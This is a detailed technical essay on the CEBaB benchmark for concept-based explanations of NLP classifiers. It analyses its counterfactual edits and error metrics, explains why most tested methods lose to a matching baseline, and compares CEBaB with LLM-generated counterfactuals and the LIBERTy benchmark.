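# CEBaB and the failure of concept-based explanation methods

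## How CEBaB measures a concept's effect on a prediction

CEBaB (the Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark) is a dataset of short restaurant reviews and rewritten versions of them in which one thing about the meal has changed. Eight researchers at the Technion, Stanford University and Ghent University built it to test methods for explaining language models' predictions, and presented it at NeurIPS in 2022. They found that most of the methods they tested could not beat a simple baseline, which compares the model's output on a review with its output on another real review that has the desired properties (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022).

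### Concepts, correlations and counterfactual texts

The models to be explained are sentiment classifiers, which take a review as input and output five probabilities, one for each rating from one star to five. Abraham and colleagues concentrated on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained it further on restaurant reviews. They also ran RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of network. All four are small by present standards.

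Suppose BERT gives a review five stars and somebody wants to know why. Many explanation methods score each word in the review for its contribution to the prediction. These scores can be hard to use, since "excellent" may describe the lobster or the waiter, and a long text contains many words. A concept-based explanation uses properties of the situation that the text describes, such as the quality of the food. In *LIBERTy*, a later benchmark of the same kind, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue that concept-based explanations are closer to how people think and easier to communicate, though researchers have studied them less than word-level ones. CEBaB has four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise), and each can be positive, negative or unknown, where unknown means that the text expresses no view on that concept.

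Good service and good food tend to occur together. Subtracting a classifier's average prediction for reviews that complain about the service from its average for reviews that praise it therefore mixes the effect of service with the effect of food. Suppose a classifier gives five stars if the reviewer liked the food and two if not, regardless of the service. If 80% of the reviews that praise the service also praise the food, against 20% of those that complain about the service, the first group averages 4.4 stars and the second 2.6. The difference is 1.8 stars, even though service has no effect on the predictions.

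The cause is a confounder, something that influences both the concept under study and the outcome, so that the two correlate beyond any causal effect. Here it might be good management, which improves the service and also raises the prediction by improving the food. Confounders are often not recorded in the data. In *Effects of Multi-Aspect Online Reviews with Unobserved Confounders*, a study of how Yelp reviews affect the number of customers a restaurant gets, Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2021) give the example of diners' personal tastes, which can shape both the opinions in the reviews and the restaurant's popularity.

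Explanation methods can fall into the same trap. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using pictures in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. When they flipped the colour of a bar and changed nothing else, the network made the same prediction as before, so colour had no effect on it. TCAV, an explanation method that works from the direction of a concept in a network's internal representation, nevertheless gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible. (TCAV is also among the methods that CEBaB tests.)

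Goyal and colleagues could flip the colour because they controlled the process that drew the bars. Nobody has that control over restaurant reviews. The equivalent for a review would be a counterfactual text, the review that the same diner would have written if the food had been bad and everything else had stayed the same. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, describe the general difficulty, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. We can observe only one of the two outcomes in any single case, since a patient, for example, either took the drug or did not. A classifier removes half of this difficulty because anyone can run it on any text. The counterfactual text is still missing, so CEBaB uses texts that people were paid to write. These can only approximate the true counterfactual, which is why *Causal Proxy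 Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) calls the edits "approximate counterfactuals".

### Three effects and the questions they answer

Abraham and colleagues treat a review as the last step of a process. It starts from a state of affairs, *u*, which covers everything about one person's visit to one restaurant. That state influences the four concepts, and together with them it shapes the text *x*. The classifier *N* then turns the text into probabilities. The individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) of changing a concept *C* to a new value *c′* keeps *u* as it was, changes *C*, and compares the outputs:

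ICaCE = E[ *N*(*x*) | do(*C* = *c′*, *U* = *u*) ] − *N*(*x* as actually written)

The "do" marks values that someone sets from outside, as opposed to values that one merely finds in the data. The E stands for an average, which the definition needs because the same altered visit could have led to many slightly different reviews. In practice there is usually one rewritten text, *x′*, and the estimate is plain subtraction:

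estimated ICaCE = *N*(*x′*) − *N*(*x*)

The result is a list of five numbers, one per star rating. They sum to zero because one rating can gain probability only if the others lose the same amount in total.

Averaging this over all pairs of texts with the same change gives the causal concept effect (CaCE), which Goyal and colleagues had introduced for images. Using human readers' star ratings for the two texts instead of the classifier's outputs gives the average treatment effect (ATE), a standard quantity in statistics.

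ICaCE measures how the classifier's output for a single review would have changed if, for example, a diner who liked the food had been served bad food instead. CaCE measures the food's effect on the classifier's output across diners in general. The ATE measures the effect on human ratings, which is how many stars a change in the food adds or removes when somebody reads the review and rates it.

Abraham and colleagues scored the methods on the individual effect rather than on CaCE, because they consider the most practical question about a model to be why it gave a particular output for an actual input. Another reason to use individual effects is that an average can be right even when every individual estimate is wrong. If worse food lowers one review's rating by three stars and another's by one, a method that estimates two stars for both gets the average right but both individual effects wrong.

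### Building the dataset

Christopher Potts, one of CEBaB's authors, downloaded the original reviews from the restaurant-booking site OpenTable in 2010. Abraham and colleagues sampled 2,299 of them, covering 1,084 restaurants in the United States. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rewrote and labeled them between 31 January and 24 February 2022. Those who rewrote reviews earned 25 cents per text.

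Each editor received a review and a goal, such as making the food negative or removing any opinion of it, with the instruction to keep everything else constant. Abraham and colleagues illustrate this with a toy review that praises the lobster and the decor, complains of a rude waiter, and gives four stars overall. If the lobster is terrible instead, the rating drops to two stars. If the review doesn't mention the lobster, the rating is three, and if the waiter is friendly, it is five. The edits expanded the dataset from 2,299 original reviews to 15,089 texts. Many edits changed much more than an adjective. The distances between originals and their edits, measured in characters as a share of the longer text, cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, so some editors came close to writing a new review.

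Other workers then labelled the results, with five labels for each judgement. A label counts if at least three of the five agree. Under this rule, 99% of the concept edits received the label the editor intended, and 88% of the texts have a majority star rating. Individual labellers still disagree on some judgements. In a sample record from Abraham and colleagues, a customer complains that the restaurant had overbooked and ignored a reservation. All five labellers marked the service as negative, and four of the five gave one star. For noise, which the review does not mention, four chose "unknown" and one chose "negative".

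CEBaB measures a concept's effect using edit pairs, which are two texts from the same original that differ in the label of only one concept. In one pair from the dataset, the food goes from "average" to "above average" while the service stays terrible, and the majority rating rises from two stars to three. Two edits of the same original can also form a pair, so pairs far outnumber originals. There are about 3,500 pairs for food and 1,600 for noise. Of the noise pairs, 1,145 are between negative and positive, and fewer than 500 involve the value "unknown", so the estimates for hiding a remark about noise are based on much less data than the others.

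When Abraham and colleagues divided the texts into training and test data, they kept each original together with all its edits, so that no classifier is tested on a variant of a text it saw in training. If any text in such a group lacked a majority label, they put the whole group in the training data. This makes the test data unambiguous, but it also leaves the reviews on which people disagreed most out of the evaluation.

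The training data come in two sets. The "inclusive" set has all 11,728 texts, and the "exclusive" set has 1,755, one from each family. The exclusive set is needed because a classifier trained on a review and its edited versions could learn causal effects trivially, from texts that differ in little besides the food and the rating. Real training data seldom include such edited versions. In the main experiments, the classifiers were trained only on the exclusive set, and the explanation methods did not use the edited versions either.

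To check whether a classifier trained this way responded to the concepts anything like the way people do, the table compares the concepts' average effect on human ratings (ATE) with their average effect on BERT's predictions (CaCE), both in stars. For this comparison, Abraham and colleagues reduced BERT's five probabilities to the single most probable rating and averaged over five training runs.

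| Concept | Negative to positive: people | BERT | Negative to unknown: people | BERT | Positive to unknown: people | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 1.00 | −1.02 | −0.82 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.79 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.47 | −0.23 |

Changing a concept from negative to positive shifts both people's ratings and BERT's predictions most for food and least for noise, and for these two concepts the shifts are nearly the same size in people and BERT. Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has captured the real-world effects. I would put it a little more weakly, because BERT's shifts are larger than people's by about 0.4 stars for service and 0.3 for ambiance.

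Because of that gap, an explanation method that reported an effect of 0.98 stars for service would describe human readers correctly but not BERT, the model it has to explain.

The averages also depend on which reviews they include. For human ratings of food, the average changes from negative to unknown (1.37 stars) and from unknown to positive (1.02) add up to 2.39, but the average direct change from negative to positive is 1.84. Within any one trio of texts, the two steps would add up exactly to the direct change. The averages don't because each covers a different set of edit pairs.

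### Scoring an explanation

An explanation method receives a review and a proposed change, and predicts the change's effect. The ICaCE error is the distance between that prediction and the effect measured on the edit pair, averaged over all pairs, so lower is better. Similarly, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) evaluates language models' own written explanations by comparing a concept's causal effect on the model's answer with the effect that the explanation implies.

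Both the measured effect and the prediction are lists of five numbers, which one can picture as arrows with a direction and a length. Abraham and colleagues use three distances between them:

- Cosine distance compares direction only. It is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.
- Norm difference compares size only: it is the gap between the two lengths.
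- L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the tips of the arrows, and depends on both direction and size.

An invented example shows how much the three metrics can disagree. A classifier gives a review the probabilities (.05, .05, .10, .30, .50) for one to five stars. After an edit that makes the food bad, the output is (.40, .30, .20, .05, .05). The effect is the difference, (.35, .25, .10, −.25, −.45), and its length is about 0.68. One method predicts exactly half of this effect. Its cosine distance is 0, and its L2 distance and norm difference are both 0.34. Another method predicts the exact opposite effect, with bad food raising the rating as much as it actually lowers it. Its norm difference is 0, a perfect score, even though its cosine distance is 2, the worst possible, and its L2 distance is 1.36, twice the length of the effect.

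So a low norm difference means little without also comparing direction. All three distances also treat the star ratings as five unordered categories. If an edit moves half of the probability from five stars to one, predicting that this half moves to two stars gets the same score on every distance as predicting that it moves to four, though the first prediction is nearly right and the second is far off.

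Abraham and colleagues report the three distances separately and let the user choose among them, since a user may care more about direction or about size. Toker and colleagues still use all three in 2026, but average them into one number. In the example above, that average would be 0.23 for the method that predicted half the effect and 1.12 for the one that predicted its opposite.

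## Why most of the tested methods lost to a simple baseline

Abraham and colleagues scored seven methods this way, including the baseline. Approx, CONEXP and S-Learner need only the classifier's outputs on reviews. TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM also need the classifier's representation of a review, a long list of numbers that the network computes from the text and its last layers convert into star probabilities.

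### How each method predicts an effect

Take the toy review with the excellent lobster, the fine decor and the rude waiter, and suppose the food changes from positive to negative. The baseline, Approx (short for approximate counterfactuals), picks another original review that has the labels the rewritten text should have: negative food, positive ambiance, negative service and nothing about noise. It then subtracts one output from the other:

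Approx = *N*(matched review) − *N*(*x*)

A separate classifier supplies the labels. Its BERT version scores 0.87 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives each label equal weight. Apart from the labels, the matched review can differ from the first in any way, because a different diner usually wrote it about a different restaurant.

CONEXP, short for conditional expectation, compares group averages:

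CONEXP = average *N* over reviews with negative food − average *N* over reviews with positive food

This comparison produced the spurious 1.8 stars for service in the earlier example. It also gives the same prediction for every review.

S-Learner comes from statistical research on treatment effects. It fits a logistic regression, *E*, that predicts the classifier's output from the four concept labels alone, and then runs the regression with and without the change:

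S-Learner = *E*(labels with negative food) − *E*(labels as they are)

The regression includes all four labels, so it can separate the effect of food from that of service. But it gives two reviews with the same labels the same prediction, no matter how much their texts differ.

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) treats each representation as a point in space. It finds a flat boundary between reviews that mention the food and reviews that don't, and takes the direction *v* that crosses this boundary at a right angle. The predicted effect on star rating *k* is how quickly the classifier's score for that rating rises as the review's point moves along *v*:

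TCAV for rating *k* = gradient of *N*ₖ · *v*

ConceptSHAP uses the same directions together with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds. Here the players are the four concepts. For any set *S* of concepts, the method keeps only the review's position along the directions in *S*, has a small network rebuild a representation from those few numbers, and runs the classifier on the result. Calling that output *η*(*S*), the share that belongs to food is

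ConceptSHAP = weighted average over *S* of [ *η*(*S* with food) − *η*(*S*) ]

The other three concepts form eight sets, from the empty set to the set of all three. The weights give each set size the same total influence.

INLP and CausaLM both remove the concept from the representation and compare the predictions before and after:

predicted effect = output without the concept − *N*(*x*)

INLP (Iterative Nullspace Projection) trains a linear classifier to detect the concept in the representation, deletes the part of the representation that the classifier relies on, and repeats with a new classifier. Abraham and colleagues ran ten rounds, and after four or five the concept was no longer detectable above chance. (*LEACE* (2023) later gave a formula that removes a concept in one step, with a proof that no linear classifier can detect it afterwards.) CausaLM retrains the language model and penalizes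 it if a second network can recover the concept from its representations. A further training task preserves information about one possible confounder, the concept most correlated with the removed one. CausaLM then trains a new classifier on the new representations.

### The scores

The table gives the errors for BERT when it predicts ratings from one to five stars, averaged over five training runs. The random explainer outputs the difference between two random sets of probabilities.

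| Method | L2 distance | Cosine distance (direction) | Norm difference (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random explainer | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Approx | 0.81 | 0.61 | **0.44** |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | **0.74** | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| INLP | 0.80 | **0.59** | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Approx is clearly the best method on size. On direction, it is about level with INLP, whose score has a standard deviation of 0.03 across training runs. S-Learner is close behind on direction and has the lowest L2 error. CONEXP, TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM do not beat Approx on any of the three distances. TCAV is exactly at chance on direction, and ConceptSHAP is worse than random guessing on both direction and L2.

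Random guessing is easy to beat on L2, because a method can do better by always predicting no effect. Such a method's L2 distance and norm difference would both equal the length of the true effect. CausaLM fits this pattern on the LSTM, scoring 0.76 on both distances with a cosine error of 1.00, so its predictions there must have been close to zero. Approx scored 0.86 on the LSTM, worse than predicting no effect. For BERT, TCAV comes close to the same pattern, which puts the error of predicting no effect at about 0.8. Approx is no better than that, and S-Learner is better by less than a tenth.

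Abraham and colleagues report that TCAV predicts the size of effects well when the classifier only has to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and badly when there are more ratings. They leave the reason open, but near-zero predictions may also explain this result. With two classes, most edits barely change the output, so a prediction close to zero is often nearly right.

Approx probably wins on size and S-Learner on L2 because S-Learner averages and Approx does not. Approx's estimate is the difference between two actual outputs, which is about as large as a real effect, but peculiarities of the matched review can give it the wrong direction. S-Learner's regression draws on many reviews, so their peculiarities cancel out, but the averaging also makes the predicted effect smaller.

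The ranking changes with the model. On GPT-2, S-Learner equals Approx on direction (0.59 each), beats it on L2 (0.60 against 0.72) and is slightly better on size (0.40 against 0.41). INLP's direction score worsens to 1.00 on GPT-2. This happens in the five-class, three-class and two-class versions of the task, with no visible variation between training runs, so an unlucky run can't be the reason. Abraham and colleagues list the same five-class score on the public leaderboard with their code, but don't explain it.

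The ranking also depends on the task. With two classes, CONEXP beats Approx on direction for all four models. An effect can then only go up or down, so the cosine distance is either 0 or 2, and half its average is the share of effects whose direction the method gets wrong. For BERT, that share is 32% with CONEXP and about 38% with Approx.

### Where the errors come from

TCAV and ConceptSHAP receive no information about which way the concept changes. This alone can account for a cosine error of 1, by an argument that Abraham and colleagues do not make themselves. Suppose a method predicts the same arrow *p* for a change and for its reverse. If the true effect of the change is *e*, the effect of the reverse is −*e*. With an angle *θ* between *p* and *e*, the two cosine distances are

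1 − cos *θ* and 1 + cos *θ*

and their average is exactly 1, whatever *p* is. A prediction that is nearly perfect for one change, with a distance of 0.1, has a distance of 1.9 for the reverse. Such a method can't do well on L2 either. The distances from *p* to *e* and to −*e* add up to at least twice the length of *e*, so on average the method does no better than predicting no effect.

The argument requires that CEBaB score both a change and its reverse. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, which shares four authors with CEBaB, reprints the scores of Approx, S-Learner and INLP and describes them as covering all directions of change. The argument holds only approximately, because TCAV's prediction depends somewhat on the text, and a change and its reverse start from different texts. It still fits the results closely, since TCAV's cosine error is always between 0.99 and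 1.02 across four models and three versions of the task.

ConceptSHAP's predictions depend on the text as well, and its error rises above 1 for BERT and RoBERTa. This may be because a Shapley share measures what a concept adds to the current prediction. Good food gets a positive share because it raises the rating, but any change from good food lowers the rating, so the share and the effect have opposite signs. Reversing the sign of all ConceptSHAP's predictions for BERT would cut its error from 1.11 to 0.89.

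The concept directions were also a poor fit because Abraham and colleagues trained them to separate reviews that mention a concept, favourably or not, from reviews that don't. Moving a review along the food direction roughly corresponds to saying more about the food, which could raise or lower the rating. Directions from bad food to good food might have given quite different results. Ramaswamy (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations*, found that explanations of this type change a great deal depending on which examples define the concepts. The directions did carry information about sentiment, though, since a small network could recover more than 90% of the classifier's above-chance accuracy from a review's position along the four of them.

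INLP and CausaLM can only model removing a concept, which means changing its label to "unknown". Such changes make up about 30% of all changes in the dataset if each edit pair is counted in both directions. When praise turns into a complaint, INLP can still get the direction of the effect right, because removing the praise also lowers the rating. But it will underestimate the size of the effect, since removing praise of the food lowers BERT's predictions less than half as much as replacing it with a complaint.

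Another 30% of the changes add an opinion to a review that had none. A removal method has nothing to remove there, so it makes the same prediction whether the new opinion is good or bad. Even a method that removed concepts perfectly would therefore have a cosine error of about 0.3, which makes INLP's 0.59 look rather good. CausaLM does worse, and Abraham and colleagues suspect this is because it predicts with a newly trained model, whereas INLP works on the original one.

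CONEXP receives the old and new values but ignores confounders, which matters less than one might expect. In *Causal Proxy Models*, Wu and colleagues also tested a method that predicts the average effect measured on edit pairs in the training data, which is largely free of confounding. For BERT, this method's errors were 0.80 on L2, 0.69 on direction and 0.64 on size, hardly different from CONEXP's.

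The larger problem seems to be using one average effect for every review. The same complaint might move probability from five stars to four in one review and from two stars to one in another, and CEBaB's distances compare these effects as vectors, which are at right angles. Approx subtracts the classifier's actual output for the review, so its prediction always starts from the correct probabilities. This may matter more than how well the reviews are matched, as Wu and colleagues found that a review picked at random did even better on direction than a matched one.

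### Whether losing means failing

Several of the methods were designed for tasks other than the one CEBaB tests. TCAV originally produced one number for a whole dataset, the share of inputs for which moving towards the concept raises the score of a given class. ConceptSHAP originally divided a classifier's accuracy among concepts it discovered itself. CausaLM estimates an average effect, and INLP began as a way to remove bias from word representations.

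Abraham and colleagues had to make these outputs comparable with an individual effect, and they justify each change. For TCAV, they used the raw gradient, compressed to between −1 and 1, and they note that its inventors had suggested considering the strength of the response. For ConceptSHAP, they replaced accuracy with class probabilities and supplied the four labelled concepts, so that it would explain the same things as the other methods. For CausaLM, they only left out the final averaging.

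These choices are reasonable, but some of the resulting scores are less informative than others. A gradient describes the response to a tiny step, so it doesn't show how large a step it takes to turn good food into bad. TCAV's error in estimating the size of an effect is therefore weak evidence against it.

The methods also had unequal information, as Abraham and colleagues show in a comparison of what each one can access:

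| Method | Access to the classifier | Concept labels when explaining a review | Controls for confounders, according to Abraham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | Outputs | All four, predicted | No |
| CONEXP | Outputs | Old and new value of the changed concept | No |
| S-Learner | Outputs | All four, predicted | Yes |
| TCAV | Weights | None | No |
| ConceptSHAP | Weights | None | No |
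| INLP | Weights | None | No |
| CausaLM | Training procedure | None | Yes |

Although Approx has a "No" in the last column, it chooses a review with the same labels for the other three concepts, which controls for them much as S-Learner does. Approx is simple, but it uses more information than most of its competitors.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the labels allow Approx and S-Learner to outperform CONEXP, which has only the direction of the change, and TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM, which have neither. They argue that the methods should be compared anyway because a benchmark should put approaches with different assumptions on a common scale. INLP's result on BERT gives this argument some support, since it matched Approx on direction without any labels.

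TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM all needed labelled reviews to learn the concepts. Anyone who has such reviews can train a label classifier on them and run Approx without access to the model's weights. So even if the comparison gave the methods unequal information, Approx is still the better choice for a user who wants to know how worse food would change the prediction for a particular review.

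It is much less clear that the methods fail at their original jobs, because CEBaB did not test whether TCAV's dataset-wide share or ConceptSHAP's division of accuracy is right. Other tests do give reasons for doubt. The original form of TCAV made a clear error in Goyal and colleagues' test with coloured bars. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (Kumar, 2026) found that many visually convincing concept-based explanations of image classifiers were not faithful to the models.

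A fairer comparison would give the losing methods the information they lacked. One could train TCAV's directions on good versus bad food and flip the sign to match the direction of the change. Abraham and colleagues did not try this, but they suggest something similar for INLP, which they think might decisively beat the baseline if it could use the labels and the direction of the change.

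## Whether edited texts are the right standard of truth

All of these scores use a crowdworker's rewritten review in place of the true counterfactual text. If the edits are poor substitutes, an explanation method can lose points even when its explanation is correct.

### What agreement between editors can show

CEBaB contains 176 pairs of texts in which the two texts are different edits of the same review, made with the same goal. Abraham and colleagues used these pairs to check how much noise the editing adds. In 132 of the pairs, both edits have a majority star rating, and in most of those the two ratings are within one star of each other.

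One star is a large difference by CEBaB's standards, about as much as turning bad service into good service adds to human ratings on average. Random differences between editors largely cancel out in averages over hundreds of pairs, but the ICaCE error compares a method with one edit at a time. Suppose the effect measured on an edit pair is the true effect *e* plus noise that averages zero and is unrelated to the method's prediction *p*. Then

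average squared L2 distance = |*e* − *p*|² + average of |noise|²

so even a method that predicted every true effect exactly would have an error above zero. The check doesn't tell us how far above, because it compares human ratings and not the outputs of a classifier. Running BERT on both edits of each pair would give an estimate.

Two editors can also agree and both be wrong, because all the editors were told to keep everything else constant and so share any bias that instruction causes. A diner who had been served a bad meal might have written a longer review or been less patient with the waiter, and comparing edits with each other cannot reveal this.

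Some edits don't keep everything else constant either. Abraham and colleagues print a random sample of eight edit pairs, including "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The first editor had to make the ambiance negative, and the second had to remove any opinion of it. A majority of three out of five labellers chose the intended label in both cases. The rating rises from one star to five, so CEBaB records a gain of four stars for dropping a complaint about the ambiance, compared with an average gain of 0.91. A method that predicted a gain of one star would score badly on this pair, even though its answer is more sensible than the reference.

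### Language models as editors

If a crowdworker's edit can serve as the reference, a language model's edit might serve as the explanation. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, tried this with ChatGPT. They began with a minimum requirement for explanations, order-faithfulness, which says that an explanation must rank concept changes in the order of their true causal effects. For an explanation method *S* and two changes,

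average *S*(change 1) > average *S*(change 2) exactly when CaCE(change 1) > CaCE(change 2)

The estimated effect sizes may be wrong as long as their order is right. Knowing the order is often enough in practice, for example to find out whether a hiring model gives more weight to gender than to experience.

Gat and colleagues then proved a theorem in two parts. The first part says that methods based on approximated counterfactuals are always order-faithful. The proof is short, because their definition of an approximated counterfactual already requires the model's output on it to be right on average:

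*N*(approximated text) = *N*(true counterfactual) + *ε*, where *ε* averages zero

If the errors *ε* average zero, they cancel, the average estimate equals the CaCE, and the order comes out right. The result depends almost entirely on that assumption. If the errors for the two changes instead average *b*₁ and *b*₂, the order comes out wrong whenever *b*₂ − *b*₁ is larger than the true gap, CaCE(change 1) − CaCE(change 2). An editor who exaggerates every change by the same amount doesn't affect the order, but one who exaggerates bad service more than bad food may reverse it. Whether ChatGPT or a crowdworker meets the assumption is an empirical question. The theorem also concerns averages, whereas CEBaB scores individual effects.

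The second part covers non-causal methods, which use only the texts, the model's outputs and the value of the concept in question. Any such method will rank the concepts' effects in the wrong order in some situation. Suppose better food adds two stars to a model's prediction and better service adds one, and the method ranks them correctly. Suppose also that a hidden factor, bad management, is present exactly when the food is bad. A second model gives two stars more than the first if the food is bad, and two stars fewer if the management is bad. These adjustments cancel on every review in the data, so the two models' outputs are identical and the method gives both the same explanation. But if someone improves the food and leaves the management alone, the second model's prediction rises by 2 − 2 = 0 stars, which is less than for service. (The published proof gives the two adjustments the opposite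 signs, which would make food's effect larger, but swapping the signs fixes it.) The proof shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

In their CEBaB experiments, Gat and colleagues asked ChatGPT to change one concept in a review and keep the other three fixed. They also trained a small model, T5, on CEBaB's human edits to write similar ones. A third approach, learned matching, uses an encoder, a network that turns texts into lists of numbers. The encoder is trained to place a review close to ChatGPT's rewrites of it and to reviews with the same labels for the other concepts. The table gives the errors averaged over the three distances, 24 concept changes and five classifiers. Two of the classifiers were Llama 2 chat models that had no training on the reviews. The last column gives the errors when predictions are averaged over ten rewrites or ten matched reviews.

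| Method | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random match | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Random match picks any review that has the new value of the changed concept and ignores the other three concepts. Its direction error for BERT is 0.62, compared with 0.58 for Approx and 1.00 for guessing. Matching the other three concepts accounts for only about a tenth of Approx's advantage over guessing. The rest comes from knowing the changed concept's new value and starting with the classifier's actual output, which both methods do. Matching helps more on L2, where the error is 0.96 for Random match and 0.81 for Approx.

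Ten random reviews (0.54) also do better than one matched review (0.58), so the peculiarities of a single matched review seem to cause much of Approx's error.

CEBaB's standard favors methods that produce what a human editor would. By that standard, ChatGPT's rewrites looked like major progress, cutting Approx's error almost in half. The best generator had learned from human edits of the same kind as the reference. When Gat and colleagues added the reference edits themselves to the pool of candidates, learned matching usually selected them, and its error fell from 0.52 to 0.09.

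Gat and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets about topics such as abortion and climate change, edited to alter the writer's apparent age, gender or job. ChatGPT's rewrites again did better, with an average error of 0.39 against 0.59 for the best matching method. Here GPT-4 had written the reference texts, so one OpenAI model was predicting another's edits, which Gat and colleagues note as a limitation.

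### Counterfactuals from a known process

LIBERTy, the benchmark that Toker and colleagues published in January 2026, has no editor. Its texts come from a process that the researchers specified completely, so they can change one concept and run the process again. One of its three datasets consists of invented interviews between a nurse and a human resources officer. The nurse's department depends on gender *G*, race *R* and a random number *ε*:

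department = 0.5*G* + 0.4*R* + 0.4 + *ε*, rounded and kept between 0 and 3

Here 1 stands for intensive care and 2 for psychiatry. In one example from Toker and colleagues, the nurse is an African American man (*G* = 1, *R* = 0) who works in psychiatry. A random number of 0.8 would produce this, since 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2. Keeping the 0.8 and setting *G* to 0 shows where the same nurse would have worked as a woman. The sum is then 1.2, which rounds to 1, so she works in intensive care, as in the published counterfactual.

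GPT-4o then turns the values into an interview, using a persona (here, a set of fun facts about the nurse) and a template that fixes the questions and their order. For the counterfactual text, it gets the updated values with the same persona and template. Toker and colleagues set it to always choose the most probable next word, because random word choices could not be recorded and repeated. That setting alone would yield a single, rather generic text for each combination of values, but the personas and templates add variety. The result is a structural counterfactual, a text produced by changing one variable in a fully specified process and rerunning it with the rest of the randomness fixed.

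The other two datasets work the same way. In one, patients describe their symptoms in the style of a medical forum, and the model has to diagnose migraine, sinusitis or influenza. Its templates come from 1,310 posts on Reddit. In the other, the model grades job applicants from their personal statements, and gender affects the grade only through other concepts such as education and work experience. The texts average more than 300 words. Together, the three datasets have about 3,200 pairs of an original text and its counterfactual.

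Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. They trained three of the models on LIBERTy's texts (DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5) and prompted the other two, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, without training. Seven methods predict individual effects:

| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
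| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, DeBERTa without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The order score applies order-faithfulness to single texts. It is the share of cases in which a method correctly identifies which of two changes raises the probability of a given answer more, so guessing would score about 0.5. LEACE applies only to concepts that can be absent and requires access to the model's internals, so its scores cover only the disease data and the three trained models.

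The eighth method, ConceptSHAP, only ranked concepts by their importance across a whole dataset. That task is closer to its original purpose than the one CEBaB gave it, but ConceptSHAP still ordered only 33% to 45% of concept pairs correctly, depending on the dataset. The best of the matching methods ordered 78% to 88% correctly.

### Why the ranking reversed

Generated counterfactuals beat every form of matching on CEBaB but lose to all of them on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues attribute this to how each benchmark gets its reference texts. People and language models both change a concept by editing the text as little as possible, so a model that imitates human editing does well on CEBaB whether or not it has captured the causal effect. Imitating human editing doesn't help on LIBERTy, because its reference texts come from the same process that generated the originals.

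This is plausible, but part of the gap may have a simpler cause. The two benchmarks measure different effects. CEBaB's edit pairs differ in the label of one concept, while changing a nurse's gender in LIBERTy can also change the nurse's department. Gemini's prompt listed the concepts that might change as a result, but not the equations that determine how. The matching methods choose from texts that the process generated, which already reflect these dependencies. Some changes, such as a change in a nurse's seniority, affect no other part of the background. Scoring those separately would show how much of the gap is due to missing information.

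The choice of prompt matters less. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the job applications and describe the one they adopted as the best, but it came third in their own figures, with an error of 0.57 against the lowest error of 0.54. That difference would not have changed the overall ranking.

The reversal does not hold when GPT-4o grades job applicants. In that case, generated counterfactuals have the lowest error of all methods, at 0.43, compared with 0.50 for the best form of matching.

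The winning method also has a special advantage because it measures similarity with a DeBERTa encoder trained to predict the same answers as the models under study, one of which is a DeBERTa trained on this task. Its error is 0.16 for the DeBERTa under study but 0.48 for GPT-4o, not far below Approx's 0.53.

Gat and colleagues had tried much the same idea on CEBaB, using a sentence encoder trained to predict star ratings. Its error of 0.66 was no better than that of random match. An encoder of this kind tends to place texts with the same answer close together, so it may favour matches for which the predicted effect is small. That would increase the error on CEBaB, where most edits are meant to change an opinion that affects the rating, and reduce it wherever a concept hardly matters to the model. The two benchmarks therefore give conflicting results for matching methods as well as for generated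 text.

LIBERTy's standard of truth also has weaknesses. The texts are synthetic, and people might express the same concepts differently. Thirteen annotators judged a sample and found that the texts conveyed 94% of the intended concept values, but only 85% for the job applications. If GPT-4o omits a certificate the applicant is supposed to have, the text still counts as an exact counterfactual, because the definition requires only that the process produced it. Even when the randomness in word choice is fixed, a small change in the instructions can lead GPT-4o to phrase the rest of the text differently, so the differences aren't confined to the concept.

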